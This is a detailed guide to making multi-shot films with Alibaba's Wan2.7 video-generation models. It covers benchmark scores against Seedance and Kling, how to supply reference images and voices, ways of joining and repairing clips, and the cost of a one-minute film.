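Huang and colleagues did not test Wan2.7. They tested Wan2.6, along with ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Kling 3.0, from the Chinese video company Kuaishou. These are the results for the 4- and 8-second scripts, out of 100:

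| Measure | Wan2.6 | Seedance 2.0 | Kling 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested transitions rendered | 85.1 | 97.1 | 97.4 |
| Right type, among those rendered | 51.7 | 80.2 | 39.7 |
| Cut timing | 61.8 | 70.0 | 82.4 |
| Events in the right shots | 81.9 | 88.6 | 87.1 |
| Camera | 43.6 | 58.1 | 57.8 |
| Consistency of characters and objects* | 94.9 | 94.1 | 92.0 |
| Consistency of backgrounds* | 83.2 | 86.1 | 85.8 |
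| Consistency of faces* | 59.9 | 78.3 | 58.6 |
| Overall | 71.1 | 79.6 | 74.3 |

*\* Only for videos in which the benchmark could make the comparison.*

Wan2.6's weakness was following the script. It missed about one transition in seven, and its timing score was equivalent to that of a 4-second, two-shot clip whose only cut came almost a second late. Kling timed its cuts much more accurately but made nearly all of them hard cuts. It scored 39.7 for transition type, while a system that made only hard cuts would have scored 37.5. Of the three, only Seedance usually produced the transition specified in the script.

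Wan2.6 scores highest for characters and objects, at 94.9, but only when single-take clips are left out because they have no second shot to compare. Only 84% of Wan2.6's clips had more than one shot, compared with all of Seedance's and 98% of Kling's. If single-take clips count as zero, Wan2.6 falls to 79.7, behind Seedance at 94.1 and Kling at 89.9.

That measure covers clothes, colours and body shape, while a separate one covers faces. Wan2.6 scored 59.9 for faces, which roughly corresponds to the similarity at which face-recognition software starts to accept two pictures as the same person. In the station scene, the red coat would probably have stayed more consistent across the cuts than the woman's face.

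Wan2.6 did better on the 15-second scripts, which are closest to the station script. It rendered 99.5% of the transitions, up from 75.2% in 4-second clips and 94.9% in 8-second ones. Its timing score of 68.1 beat Seedance's 51.8 but still trailed Kling's 74.5. The three models' overall scores were within about two points of one another. But Wan2.6 used only hard cuts, so it got all 100 of the requested hard cuts right and none of the 100 dissolves, fades and wipes.

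### What carries over to Wan2.7

The scores don't carry over to 2.7. Alibaba changed how users request shots between the two versions and, according to Runpod, added a planning step, so 2.7 could be better or worse at any of these tasks. The CAST-Bench result suggests it usually produces the right number of shots, but neither that benchmark nor *MSAVBench* measures when the cuts come or whether a requested dissolve is actually a dissolve. MSBench also doesn't test sound or use references, so it offers no guidance on the woman's line or on using a picture to keep her face consistent.

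Problems that many systems share are a better guide. Six of the 14, from five companies, missed significantly more cuts when the location stayed the same, and unusual camera instructions failed across the whole group. Wan2.7 may well have the same weaknesses, and writing the script to avoid them does no harm if it doesn't. Requesting a dissolve in one short clip would show whether the model can ever dissolve between shots. Until someone has tested this more widely, it is safer to ask for hard cuts and add any dissolves in editing.

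## Fixing characters, voices and places with references

The woman in the red coat will have a different face in the next clip, however carefully the script describes her. Wan2.7-r2v, the reference-to-video model, accepts pictures, video clips and voice recordings along with the script. It can also cut between shots within a clip, so a film-maker can keep the shot-level script and add labels that link each person, object or place to a file.

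### Files, labels and the limit of five

According to Alibaba Cloud's *万相2.7-参考生视频API参考*, the Chinese technical reference for the model, a request consists of a prompt and a list of files. The user marks each file as a reference image or a reference video and can attach a voice recording to either.

| Input | Formats | Limits | Counts towards the five? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference image | JPEG, PNG without transparency, BMP, WEBP | 240–8,000 pixels a side, 20 MB | Yes |
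| Reference video | MP4, MOV | 1–30 seconds, 240–4,096 pixels a side, 100 MB | Yes |
| Voice recording | WAV, MP3 | 1–10 seconds, 15 MB | No |

The user must supply one to five references, in any mix of images and videos. A file that shows a person, animal or object should show only one.

The labels follow the order of the list, with separate numbering for images and videos. In an English prompt, the first image is "Image 1" and the first video is "Video 1". The prompt can use the label alone, as in "Image 1 plays in Image 2", or add a description, as in "the cat in Image 1 plays in the room in Image 2". Adding a description is safer because it shows which part of the picture matters and makes a wrong number easy to spot. Voices have no labels, and each belongs to the image or video the user attached it to.

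It is easy to give a reference image the wrong number in a prompt, and Alibaba Cloud's own guide, *Reference-to-video*, contains such a mistake. In one example, a man plays the guitar while a woman walks past with flowers. The prompt shown to readers calls the guitar Image 2, but in the code below it, the flowers are Image 2 and the guitar is Image 3. Anyone who pasted the first prompt into the code would be using the picture of the flowers as the reference for the guitar.

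The limit of five files covers objects and places as well as people. A cast of five, the number that Alibaba Cloud advertised, therefore leaves the room and the props to be described in words. The guitar example uses all five files for two characters, the flowers, the guitar and the setting. The optional opening image, which the next section covers, doesn't count towards the limit. Characters who appear only in the text don't count either, but nothing fixes what they look like.

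With reference images alone, a clip can last up to 15 seconds. Adding a reference video reduces the maximum to 10. Alibaba Cloud's *参考生视频*, a Chinese version of the guide, gives 10 seconds as the limit in every case, but the technical reference is more specific. Requesting a 15-second clip with only images would show which limit applies, and the request is free if Alibaba's system rejects it.

### A storyboard in one picture

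One of the files can be a multi-panel image, the comic-style page that Alibaba advertised as a way to control story, framing and characters. According to Alibaba Cloud, the model recognises the panels and turns them into a sequence of shots. WaveSpeedAI's *WAN 2.7 vs WAN 2.6*, a vendor's pre-release preview, describes a nine-panel grid as an input for image-to-video, but Alibaba's documentation lists it as a reference image for r2v.

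The storyboards in Alibaba's examples have nine panels, though Alibaba doesn't require that number. In one, a tired young woman goes into a convenience store late at night, picks up a hot drink and exchanges smiles with the clerk. The prompt describes the style, mood, characters and setting, then lists nine numbered shots with their sizes. It also forbids text in the picture, perhaps because storyboards often have captions that the model could copy. Alibaba suggests describing only the important shots and letting the model fill in the rest.

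The sample code for another nine-panel story, a forest adventure, sets the video length to 10 seconds. Each shot would get about 1.1 seconds, the same as in the most crowded requests in CAST-Bench. The prompt gives no times either, so the model sets the pace. For the station scene, four panels over 15 seconds would give the woman time to put down her suitcase and speak.

A grid is better for planning compositions than for keeping a face consistent. Each face is only a small part of the picture, and if the panels show slightly different women, the model has no single face to match. The grid counts as one file, so a user could presumably add a close-up of the woman as a second reference, but Alibaba's examples all use the grid alone. Alibaba's English guide allows only one grid per request, while its Chinese reference recommends that limit.

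### Choosing what to supply

One sharp picture from the front, showing the face and the coat, is enough for many scenes. The model has to invent whatever the picture leaves out, such as the back of the coat, and may do so differently in the next clip. Alibaba accepts images that show several views of a subject, so front, side and back can share one file and one label. However, the model might copy the layout of such an image or treat the three views as three women. *MSAVBench* lists wrong numbers of people among the recurring failures of the systems it tested. Separate files for each view would use up more of the five files and give one woman several labels. It makes sense to start with one picture and add an image with several views only if her side or back comes out wrong.

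A reference video can show how someone moves and how their face changes as they turn, and it can supply their voice. But it limits each generated clip to 10 seconds, so a two-minute film needs twelve clips instead of eight. Reference images are free, while Alibaba charges for up to 5 seconds of reference video per request, in addition to the video it generates. Alibaba Cloud's *wan2.7-r2v* gives a Beijing price of 0.6 yuan a second for 720p. At that price, generating each clip of the film once would cost 72 yuan with images and 108 yuan with a reference video of 5 seconds or more. A still is the better default unless the character's way of moving matters.

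In r2v, a voice recording supplies only the sound of the voice and the prompt supplies the words, whereas in t2v the recording supplies the words and the characters' mouths follow it. Any character who speaks in more than one clip should have a recording, because otherwise the model makes up a voice each time. Alibaba recommends a sample in the same language as the prompt. If a reference video has sound, the model takes the voice from it unless the user attaches a separate recording. A photograph and a few seconds of speech are now enough to copy a voice. Before 2.7, users had to supply a video, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Reference-to-video* (2026), the March edition of the guide.

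The prompt alone can describe a room that appears in only one clip, but a room that returns later should have its own reference image, just as a recurring character should. Alibaba advises against using a video for this, so the reference should be a still image, preferably with nobody in it. A single image shows only part of the room, so if the camera turns around, the model has to make up the opposite wall.

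### Two speakers in one room

Suppose the woman goes upstairs and finds the man she was looking for. Both speak, and the film will return to the room later. The request needs three images and two voice recordings:

| Label | Picture | Voice attached |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | The woman in her red coat, facing the camera, plain background | 8 seconds of a low female voice, in English |
| Image 2 | A man of about 60 with a grey beard and a blue jumper, plain background | 8 seconds of a hoarse male voice, in English |
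| Image 3 | The empty sitting room, with a door on the left and a table on the right | None |

The prompt could read:

> A quiet evening drama, filmed realistically. The whole scene takes place in the room in Image 3. Only hard cuts. Light rain outside, no background music.
>
> Shot 1 [0–4 s] Long shot, eye level, fixed camera. The woman in Image 1 stands in the doorway on the left. The man in Image 2 sits at the table on the right, reading a letter. Nobody speaks.
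>
> Shot 2 [4–8 s] Hard cut to a close-up of the man in Image 2, eye level, fixed camera. He looks up and says in surprise, "You came back." Only he speaks.
>
> Shot 3 [8–12 s] Hard cut to a close-up of the woman in Image 1, eye level, fixed camera. She says quietly, "I saw the light." Only she speaks.
>
> Shot 4 [12–15 s] Hard cut to a long shot of both, eye level, fixed camera. The man in Image 2 stands up. The woman in Image 1 stays by the door. Nobody speaks.

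The settings would be 15 seconds, 720p, a 16:9 aspect ratio and prompt rewriting off, as in Alibaba's r2v examples. If the suitcase has to appear, it can be Image 4.

Alibaba Cloud has a similar example, in which a man approaches a woman leaning against a rusty wall and each says one line. It uses two portraits with voices and a picture of the wall. The prompt contains both lines, one after the other, and only one explicit instruction to cut. Giving each speaker a separate close-up uses more shots but gives the model fewer chances to assign a line to the wrong person. It also makes each cut a large change of view, which matters because the location stays the same.

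At the Beijing price, each attempt costs 9 yuan. Alibaba says a clip usually takes one to five minutes, though its two sample responses for 10-second clips show processing times of about 7 and 17 minutes. The link to the finished video expires after 24 hours, so the film-maker should save any clip that might supply a reference for a later scene.

### How references get confused

With several references, the model has to take the right thing from each file and apply it to the right part of the video. *OmniVBench* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) calls these tasks disentanglement and routing. If the woman's photograph was taken in a park and trees appear in the sitting room, the model has failed to separate her from her surroundings. If the man appears in her red coat, the model has applied the right feature to the wrong person.

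Li and colleagues did not test Wan2.7, but their results show which combinations of references are harder for other systems. In one set of tasks, each reference supplies content, such as a person, an object or a place. In another, the references control different aspects of the video, such as a photograph for a person's appearance and a video of someone else for the movement. All eleven systems scored 2 to 10 points out of 100 lower for disentanglement and routing on the second set. A reference video therefore needs extra care, because the model might copy the person's movements or the camera angle when the user wanted only the face.

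HappyHorse 1.0, Alibaba's other video model, can follow a prompt and still misuse a reference. On tasks that supplied line drawings, rough storyboards or simple grey 3D scenes, it scored 97 for following the prompt but only 75 for disentanglement and routing. A film-maker who gives Wan2.7 a pencil storyboard should check that the pencil style hasn't carried over into the film.

Swapped faces are most likely when two characters look alike. The labels are worth checking first, since adding an image near the top of the list renumbers every image below it. If the labels are right, different clothes, hair and positions in the frame can help the model tell the characters apart. In the example, the man has a beard and sits on the right, while the woman wears red and stands on the left.

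Blended features are harder to notice. The man might gradually take on the woman's nose or the shape of her eyes without ever looking like her. If r2v takes in references through attention, as the open Wan models do, it may mix some of her face into his because the two faces match fairly well. Separate close-ups might help, but only if the model can ignore the reference for a person who isn't in the shot. MultiShotMaster does this with a mask, but Alibaba hasn't said whether Wan2.7 has one.

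When the model copies an unwanted pose or background, the reference image is usually the cause. If the woman smiles at the camera in her only photograph, she may also smile at the camera in a scene where she hears bad news. A neutral expression and a plain background give the model less to copy by mistake. For the same reason, the picture of the room should not contain a stranger.

If a character speaks in the wrong voice, the user may have attached the recordings in the wrong order, or a reference video may include someone talking off camera. If both characters have the right voices but speak each other's lines, the prompt is the more likely cause, and each line in it should follow its speaker's label.

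When a character looks wrong in a shared shot, testing each character alone helps to find the cause. A 2-second clip at 720p with an image reference costs 1.2 yuan. If a character looks right alone but wrong beside another, the references are interfering with each other. If the character looks wrong in both clips, the reference image needs replacing. Some errors will remain even with a good image. 302.AI's testers, for example, found that the model added a strap to their handbag.

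### What the published scores mean

*MSAVBench* tests how closely three systems match their references. Its 96 scripts with references use 68 pictures of characters, 65 voice recordings and 32 pictures of places. The researchers call Alibaba's system Wan-R2V and cite the Wan2.7 website. They compared it with HappyHorse-R2V and DreamID-Omni, an open-source model.

| Similarity to the reference | Wan-R2V | HappyHorse-R2V | DreamID-Omni |
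|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.208 | 0.259 | 0.119 |
| Face | 0.368 | 0.244 | 0.054 |
| Voice | 0.657 | 0.545 | 0.535 |

All three measures work in the same way. A neural network turns the reference and the generated person or voice into two lists of numbers, a and b, and the score depends on the angle between them:

score = max(0, a·b / (|a| |b|))

A score of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and 0 means the network detects no similarity. The benchmark averages the scores.

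Image similarity uses DINOv2, a general-purpose image network. It compares the whole character, so clothes, hair, body shape and pose can all affect the score. Face similarity uses ArcFace, a face-recognition network. Voice similarity uses w2v-BERT 2.0, a speech network, to compare the sound of two voices regardless of the words.

Wan-R2V scored best on faces and voices, while HappyHorse-R2V came closer to the character's general appearance. For a story with recurring characters, the face probably matters more, because the prompt can describe a coat but not a face.

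The visual scores are low, but two photographs of the same person can also score well below 1 if the angle or light differs, and face-recognition software often accepts a match at around 0.3 to 0.4. A score of 0.368 therefore doesn't mean that Wan reproduced 37% of a face. The average may also combine very different results. Four shots with face scores of 0.70, 0.70, 0.05 and 0.02 average 0.37, and give the film-maker two good shots and two to replace. If all four shots scored 0.37, the average would be the same, but every shot would show someone who looks vaguely like the actor.

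Some of the low scores may come from the test itself. The reference characters include anime figures, which a network trained on real faces may handle poorly. A portrait also looks little like a distant view of the same person from behind, so even a correct video may score low. The researchers give no score for two real shots of one actor, which would show how high a good result could be. They checked the benchmark's overall ranking and three of its other measures against human judgments, but not these three. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing the systems than for predicting whether an audience will recognise the woman.

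A better comparison for voices is Wan2.7-t2v's score for keeping a speaker's voice the same from shot to shot, which the benchmark measures with the same method. Wan2.7-t2v scored 0.641 without any voice reference. Wan-R2V scored 0.657, so it matched a supplied voice about as closely as t2v matched its own, though on a different set of scripts.

The researchers conclude that preserving a person's appearance is harder than cloning a voice. DreamID-Omni's results support this, since its voice score almost equals HappyHorse's while its face score is close to zero. But a voice score of 0.657 isn't necessarily better than a face score of 0.368, because the scores come from different networks, and two unrelated voices may score much higher than two unrelated faces.

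Ten of the paper's 23 authors, including the project leader, work at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, which develops Wan. They had little room to favour Wan in the scoring, because the networks that calculate the scores are publicly available. The choice of competitors is a bigger limitation. Wan came first for faces, but it beat only another Alibaba model and one open-source system, as the test leaves out the reference features of Seedance and Kling. The benchmark also doesn't score how well a generated room matches its picture, even though it supplies 32 reference pictures of rooms.

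## Joining clips into a longer story and repairing them

A one-minute film needs at least four 15-second clips. At the station script's pace of four shots per clip, that makes sixteen shots and fifteen cuts. The model makes the twelve cuts inside the clips, and the other three fall between clips.

The best way to join two clips depends mostly on whether the join falls at a cut or in the middle of a shot. Joining at a cut is simplest, because viewers expect the picture to change there and the frames on either side don't have to match. A character who appears in both clips still has to look and sound the same. If a shot continues into the second clip, that clip must also match the lighting and the character's position and movement.

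### Continuing the previous clip

Wan2.7-i2v can continue an existing video. In one example from Alibaba Cloud's *Image-to-video 2.7*, a baker takes glazed bread to the oven, smells it baking and says "so good". The finished video includes the original clip, which counts towards the 15 seconds.

The input must be 2 to 10 seconds long, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Wan image-to-video API reference* (2026), so a film-maker extending a 15-second clip can submit only its ending. A 2-second ending leaves room for 13 new seconds, and a 10-second ending for only 5. Alibaba charges for the whole 15-second output. At 0.6 yuan a second, its Beijing price for 720p on the other Wan2.7 video models, each new second would cost 0.69 yuan after a 2-second ending and 1.80 yuan after a 10-second one.

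Continuation is the best method for movement because the model receives video rather than a still image. If the woman is walking, she can keep her pace. But the model receives only the ending of the earlier clip. The last 4 seconds of the station clip are a close-up of her face, so if she picks up the suitcase in the next shot and the ending is 2 seconds long, the model would have to invent the suitcase's appearance. A 5-second ending would include one second of the wider shot, with the suitcase, but leave only 10 seconds for new footage.

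The request can't include reference pictures or a sound recording to fill such gaps. The only picture it can include is the new clip's last frame, the feature that Alibaba says prevents "braking".

### Setting the first and last frames

The same model can generate a clip that starts from one image and ends on another. If the last frame of one clip becomes the first frame of the next, the picture matches at the join. But a still doesn't show how fast someone is moving, so the woman might change pace or stop when the second clip begins. This method works better at a cut or a moment with little movement.

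The main advantage of setting a clip's first and last frames is that the film-maker can choose the stills in advance. Five stills set the first and last frames of four clips, which can then be generated at the same time, and one clip can be replaced without changing the others. The request can also include a sound recording, so a character can speak a recorded line. As with continuation, the request can't include separate references, so the model has to make up the face of anyone who is missing from both stills.

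All the stills should have the same aspect ratio, because i2v bases the video's aspect ratio on the first image. The match is approximate, and in Alibaba Cloud's example a 750 by 1,000 pixel image produces an 816 by 1,104 pixel video.

### Using the same references in every clip

With r2v, the film-maker can send the same pictures and voice recordings with every request. This helps keep faces, clothes and voices the same, but the model gets no information from them about where anyone was standing or what had just happened. If the woman left her suitcase by the door, the film-maker has to mention it in the next script. The method suits joins at a cut, especially when the story moves to a new place.

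An r2v request can also include an opening image besides the five references, according to documentation from APIYI, which resells access to the model. If that image is the last frame of the previous clip, the new clip starts where the previous one ended, while the references supply the faces and voices. This is probably the best default for a story with recurring characters. However, a single frame contains no movement for the model to continue, so a shot in the middle of a fast action needs i2v.

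### Making a storyboard with Wan2.7-Image

Wan2.7-Image can generate the stills before any video is made. They cost 0.2 yuan each in Beijing, or 0.5 yuan for the Pro version, according to Alibaba Cloud's *wan2.7-image*. At the lower price, sixteen stills for the one-minute film cost 3.2 yuan, about the same as 5 seconds of video. Settling the shape of the coat at this stage is much cheaper than doing so after generating the clips. Each request is limited to 12 images, so sixteen stills take two requests, and the second should include images from the first as references.

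If every still starts its own i2v clip, the film-maker controls the composition of all sixteen shots, but the model no longer generates any of them together, and each comes with new sound. If the film-maker instead uses four stills, one to open each 15-second clip, the model generates the shots within each clip together, but only the script guides the composition of the other twelve shots.

To test what a storyboard adds, *MSAVBench* runs LTX-2.3, an open model that generates video with sound, on the same scripts in two ways. In one, the model generates each shot from text alone. In the other, it also receives a still for each shot, which Wan2.7-Image made from the script. The shots are then joined in order. The paper repeats the test with daVinci-MagiHuman, another open model.

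| Measure | LTX-2.3, text only | LTX-2.3, storyboard | daVinci, text only | daVinci, storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, out of 100 | 64.40 | 72.63 | 60.65 | 65.01 |
| Layout across shots | 0.439 | 0.670 | 0.267 | 0.422 |
| Visual consistency across shots | 0.596 | 0.762 | 0.586 | 0.816 |
| Layout within a shot | 0.348 | 0.765 | 0.494 | 0.473 |
| Speaker's voice across shots | 0.562 | 0.522 | 0.699 | 0.674 |
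| Visual quality | 0.754 | 0.732 | 0.699 | 0.685 |

Both models improved in layout across shots, which means that people and objects keep sensible positions from one shot to the next, and in visual consistency, which combines subjects, backgrounds, style, lighting and colour. LTX-2.3's biggest gain was in layout within a shot, which measures whether things are where the script puts them, but daVinci-MagiHuman gained nothing there. Voices became slightly less consistent, but a storyboard contains no sound, so it could hardly have helped with them.

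The comparison makes storyboards look slightly better than they are, because a model that generates each shot separately from text cannot match a face across shots. Any shared set of pictures might have helped, but *MSAVBench* tried only Wan2.7-Image. With the storyboard, LTX-2.3 matched Wan2.7-t2v, which scored 72.26 overall and 0.803 for visual consistency without one. Wan2.7 can already match the shots within a clip, so it would probably gain less from storyboards, but *MSAVBench* did not test Wan2.7-i2v with them.

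### How errors build up

Filling a minute by continuation takes a first clip and four extensions, if each extension continues from the last 2 seconds of the previous clip. If each extension has a 10% chance of adding a belt to the woman's coat, and the belt stays once added, the chance that the coat is still right in the last clip is 0.9⁴, or 66%. With r2v, every clip starts again from the original picture, so if it made the same error as often, each clip would have a 90% chance of being right regardless of the others.

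Checking each clip before continuing it stops errors like the belt from spreading to later clips. GroundShot, which generates shots out of order, does this check automatically. According to Lai and colleagues, a shot can supply new references only if its quality score is high enough and it has no severe fault. If a shot fails, the system first tries repairs that worked on similar faults earlier in the film.

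Gradual drift is harder to catch. A face can change so little at each join that every clip looks right beside the previous one, even when the face in the fifth clip no longer resembles the one in the first. Film-makers can catch this by comparing each clip with the original reference picture.

Storyboards can pass on errors too. *Bridging Creative Intent and Visual Quality* (2026) describes a system for making longer AI films, which its developers used to make a 10-minute film. Regenerating one still could disrupt the continuity of later scenes, so the system does so only with the film-maker's approval.

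*MSAVBench* also compared short and long scripts. LTX-2.3 with storyboards scored 75.1 on scripts of one to four shots and 72.5 on scripts of 11 to 15. LongLive, a model built for long videos and paired with a separate sound generator, fell from 66.1 to 41.6. Drift may not explain all of that drop, because the benchmark also lowers scores for missing shots. Storyboards don't guarantee stability, since Wan2.2 with storyboards and added sound fell from 71.8 to 60.1.

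### Repairing a shot by instruction

Wan2.7-videoedit accepts only videos of 2 to 10 seconds, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Wan video editing API reference* (2026). To repair a faulty shot in a 15-second clip, the filmmaker therefore has to cut the shot out, edit it and put it back. The request can also include reference pictures, up to three according to the API documentation and up to four according to Alibaba Cloud's guide to the model.

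The guide's examples include making a man drink a spoonful of soup, making a girl cry, and moving a woman to a gym. Many of them tell the model to keep everything else the same. Instructions for the station film could follow the same pattern:

| Change | Instruction | Sound setting |
|---|---|---|
| Costume | Remove the belt from the woman's coat. Keep everything else the same. | Keep original |
| Action | Make the woman put the suitcase down gently. Keep everything else the same. | Automatic |
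| Dialogue | Keep the woman's voice and tone. Change her line to: "He's home." | Automatic |
| Camera | Keep the camera fixed at eye level. Keep the woman's actions the same. | Keep original |

The default automatic setting may generate new sound if the prompt describes any. Keeping the original sound is safer when only the picture is at fault. It would be wrong if the woman were given a new line, because her lips would no longer match the words. It could also be wrong for a new action, if the original sound includes a thud from the suitcase that no longer fits.

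The model can't make a shot longer, because its duration setting only shortens the video. If a film-maker replaces a two-word line with a ten-word one in a 4-second shot, the character has to say the new line in those 4 seconds, or the film-maker has to regenerate the shot.

A belt is a good candidate for editing because it covers a small part of the picture. Making the camera circle the woman is much riskier, because the model has to generate most of the shot from scratch. Regenerating the shot with r2v at least gives the model her picture and voice to work from. Regenerating also makes more sense when a shot is missing, the events are in the wrong order or several things are wrong. Alibaba's guide shows successful edits but has no information on how often an edit changes something it shouldn't.

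Price is another reason to be selective. Alibaba charges for both the input and the output, so editing a 4-second shot is billed as 8 seconds. At Alibaba Cloud's 720p price of 0.6 yuan per second for *wan2.7-videoedit*, that is 4.8 yuan. This is cheaper than replacing a whole 15-second clip, which costs 9 yuan. But regenerating just that shot with r2v and reference images costs 2.4 yuan, so an edit has to succeed more than twice as often to save money. It may well do so for a belt, especially if the woman's performance was good and a new attempt would lose it.

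Repairs should come before continuation. If the film-maker extends a clip first and removes the belt afterwards, the extension will need the same repair.

### One pipeline or several tools

Alibaba describes Wan2.7-Video as a "single cohesive system" that handles work "from script input to image control effortlessly". For someone using it through Alibaba Cloud's programming interface, the steps look like this:

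| Step | Tool | What the user supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the story into clips | The user, or a writing tool | The story |
| Draw characters and storyboard | Wan2.7-Image | Descriptions, up to nine pictures |
| Generate from a script | t2v | Script, optional sound recording |
| Generate with set characters | r2v | Script, references, optional opening image |
| Continue a clip or set its frames | i2v | Script, end of the last clip or stills |
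| Repair a shot | videoedit | The shot, an instruction, optional pictures |
| Assemble the film | An editing program | All the clips, music |

One account covers all the Wan models, and i2v, r2v and videoedit accept requests in the same form, with a prompt, a list of files and settings such as resolution. A programmer can adapt code written for one to another fairly easily.

But each step is a separate call to a different model. The user must save each video, extract its ending or last frame, and send that to the next model with the right references and a full description of the scene. According to its Chinese reference, videoedit also accepts files by an ID from Alibaba's asset store, which saves some uploading, but the user still has to choose the files.

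A single request can't both continue a moving clip and use reference pictures of the characters. The closest substitute is r2v with an opening image, which doesn't carry over the clip's movement.

*A Text-Native Interface for Generative Video Authoring* (2026) describes how creators worked with other video generators, drawing on public tutorials and creators in the researchers' own organisation. Many used three to five tools for even a simple short video. One had to describe every element again for every shot to keep it consistent. Wan2.7 reduces this repetition within a clip, where one description can cover four or five shots, and its image and video models come from one supplier. The work between clips is much the same, though Alibaba also offers the models on the Wan website and in its Qwen app, and an app could do some of this work for the user. Calling Wan2.7 one system is fair if that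 means one supplier and a common format, but "effortlessly" is an exaggeration.

### What a one-minute film costs

Alibaba Cloud lists both t2v and r2v in Beijing at 0.6 yuan a second for 720p and 1 yuan for 1080p. One minute therefore costs 36 yuan at 720p or 60 yuan at 1080p if no clip has to be regenerated. The same minute costs about 44 or 66 yuan in Singapore, and $6 or $9 at the prices in Opper's *Wan 2.7 Text-to-Video*, a reseller's page.

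The choice of method makes little difference. These are the 720p costs in Beijing, assuming that i2v has the same price and leaving out the reference pictures:

| Method | Video requests | Seconds charged | Stills | Cost in yuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same references | 4 | 60 | 0 | 36.0 |
| First and last frames | 4 | 60 | 5 | 37.0 |
| One still for each shot | 16 | 60 | 16 | 39.2 |
| Continuation, 2-second endings | 5 | 68 | 0 | 40.8 |

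Retakes matter far more. If a share p of the generated clips is usable and each attempt is independent, the average number of attempts needed for one usable clip is

p + 2p(1 − p) + 3p(1 − p)² + … = 1/p

The cost of the film is then 36/p yuan at 720p. Halving the usable share doubles the cost.

| Usable share | Attempts per usable clip | Clips generated for four | 720p, yuan | 1080p, yuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
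| 100% | 1 | 4 | 36 | 60 |
| 50% | 2 | 8 | 72 | 120 |
| 25% | 4 | 16 | 144 | 240 |
| 10% | 10 | 40 | 360 | 600 |
| 5% | 20 | 80 | 720 | 1,200 |
| 2% | 50 | 200 | 1,800 | 3,000 |

These are averages, and some clips will need many more attempts. If 25% of attempts are usable, about one clip in 18 will need more than ten.

The usable share also depends on how many shots must be good in each clip. Suppose each shot has an 80% chance of being good, independently of the others. All four shots in a clip are then good only 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the time, and the film costs 88 yuan. Generating the sixteen shots separately would cost 45 yuan, but the shots would probably be less likely to match. The film-maker can avoid part of this trade-off by keeping the good shots from a failed clip and replacing only the bad ones.

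Published figures for retakes vary widely. The highest range from a survey of creators comes from a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which found that professionals using mainstream video models needed 20 to 50 generations on average for one acceptable shot. At that rate, the one-minute film would cost 720 to 1,800 yuan at 720p. 第一财经's *上海交大推出世界叙事模型* (2026) reports that the team gave the figure while launching its own tool, which it says reduces the number to three or fewer. The team therefore had a reason to emphasise the problem. The article doesn't give the number of creators or separate results for each model, so we can't treat the figure as a failure rate for Wan2.7.

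A 26-year-old worker at a Shanghai production company gave a much lower number in Sixth Tone's *Inside the Chinese AI Studio Shrinking Short-Drama Crews to One*, saying she usually generates a shot three to five times. At that rate, the film would cost 108 to 180 yuan. One of her examples is a sofa that has one seat in one shot and two in the next. The article doesn't name the model she uses.

*Hell Grind*, a 95-minute AI film by the American company Higgsfield, is at the other extreme. Higgsfield told Screen Daily that the first 25 minutes took 16,181 generations for 253 final shots, or about 64 per shot. The main model was ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, according to TechNode's *ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 hits Cannes with 95-minute AI film Hell Grind* (2026), so these figures aren't for Wan either. Some of the rejected clips may have been usable, since a director can generate several good versions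 of a shot and keep only one.

A film-maker can get a better estimate by generating the film's hardest clip ten times at 720p, which costs 90 yuan. The estimate will still be rough. If three of the ten clips are usable, the true share of usable clips could plausibly be from 11% to 60%, and the film could cost from 60 to about 330 yuan.

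## What multi-shot benchmarks found

Two benchmarks have tested Wan2.7's text-to-video model on multi-shot prompts. *MSAVBench*, from May 2026, ranked it second of five commercial systems. CAST-Bench, which Liu and colleagues published in November, ranked it sixth of nine. The results are more similar than these ranks suggest, because the November test included several newer models. The three models that appear in both tests finished in the same order, with ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 ahead of Wan2.7 and Wan2.7 ahead of Kuaishou's Kling 3.0. However, Wan2.7 trailed Seedance 2.0 by 3.7 points out of 100 in the first test and by 12.3 in the second.

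### Second place on MSAVBench

GPT-5.4 drafted 2,200 scripts for *MSAVBench*, and six researchers kept 286 of them. The scripts range from family dinners and chemistry experiments to perfume advertisements, and about a third are set in unreal places, such as a frozen tropical desert. Each has 2 to 15 shots, with an average of 7.7. The default length is 15 seconds, which allows about two seconds per shot in an average script and one second in a 15-shot script, compared with 3.75 seconds in the station script.

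The benchmark has 20 measures, two of which apply only to reference pictures and voices. The other 18 form 11 categories of equal weight, because five measures of visual consistency count as one category and four measures of speech as another. The total also depends on how many of the requested shots exist:

score = 100 × (valid shots / requested shots) × average of the 11 categories

If a model left the close-up out of the four-shot station script, a score of 80 would fall to 60. Before applying this penalty, the benchmark runs a cut detector, then uses Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model to check for shots that the detector wrongly split or merged. Footage that matches nothing in the script doesn't count as a valid shot.

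These are the main results for the commercial systems, including OpenAI's Sora 2:

| Measure | Seedance 2.0 | Wan2.7 | Kling 3.0 | HappyHorse 1.0 | Sora 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, out of 100 | 75.92 | 72.26 | 72.25 | 71.89 | 71.19 |
| Narrative coherence | 0.816 | 0.822 | 0.796 | 0.825 | 0.852 |
| Camera | 0.801 | 0.617 | 0.846 | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Layout within a shot | 0.822 | 0.783 | 0.609 | 0.628 | 0.722 |
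| Layout across shots | 0.809 | 0.680 | 0.741 | 0.632 | 0.717 |
| Visual consistency across shots | 0.808 | 0.803 | 0.856 | 0.790 | 0.808 |
| Speaker's voice across shots | 0.573 | 0.641 | 0.657 | 0.673 | 0.520 |
| Word error rate (lower is better) | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Sound out of step with picture, seconds | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

Wan2.7's lead over Kling is a hundredth of a point, so the two tied. All five systems are within five points of one another.

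Wan2.7 scored 0.822 for narrative coherence, which Alibaba had advertised as a strength, but almost every system did well on this measure. Qwen3.5 produces the score by looking at frames from across the video and answering yes-or-no questions about whether events come in the right order, follow from one another and reach an end. The 16 systems in the main results all scored between 0.745 and 0.852. JavisDiT++, an open model that finished third from last overall, scored 0.818, slightly more than Seedance 2.0. The researchers generated JavisDiT++'s shots one at a time and joined them in script order, so the events were unlikely to be out of order. Wan2.7's score shows that it can film a story someone else has put in order, a useful ability that most of the tested systems share.

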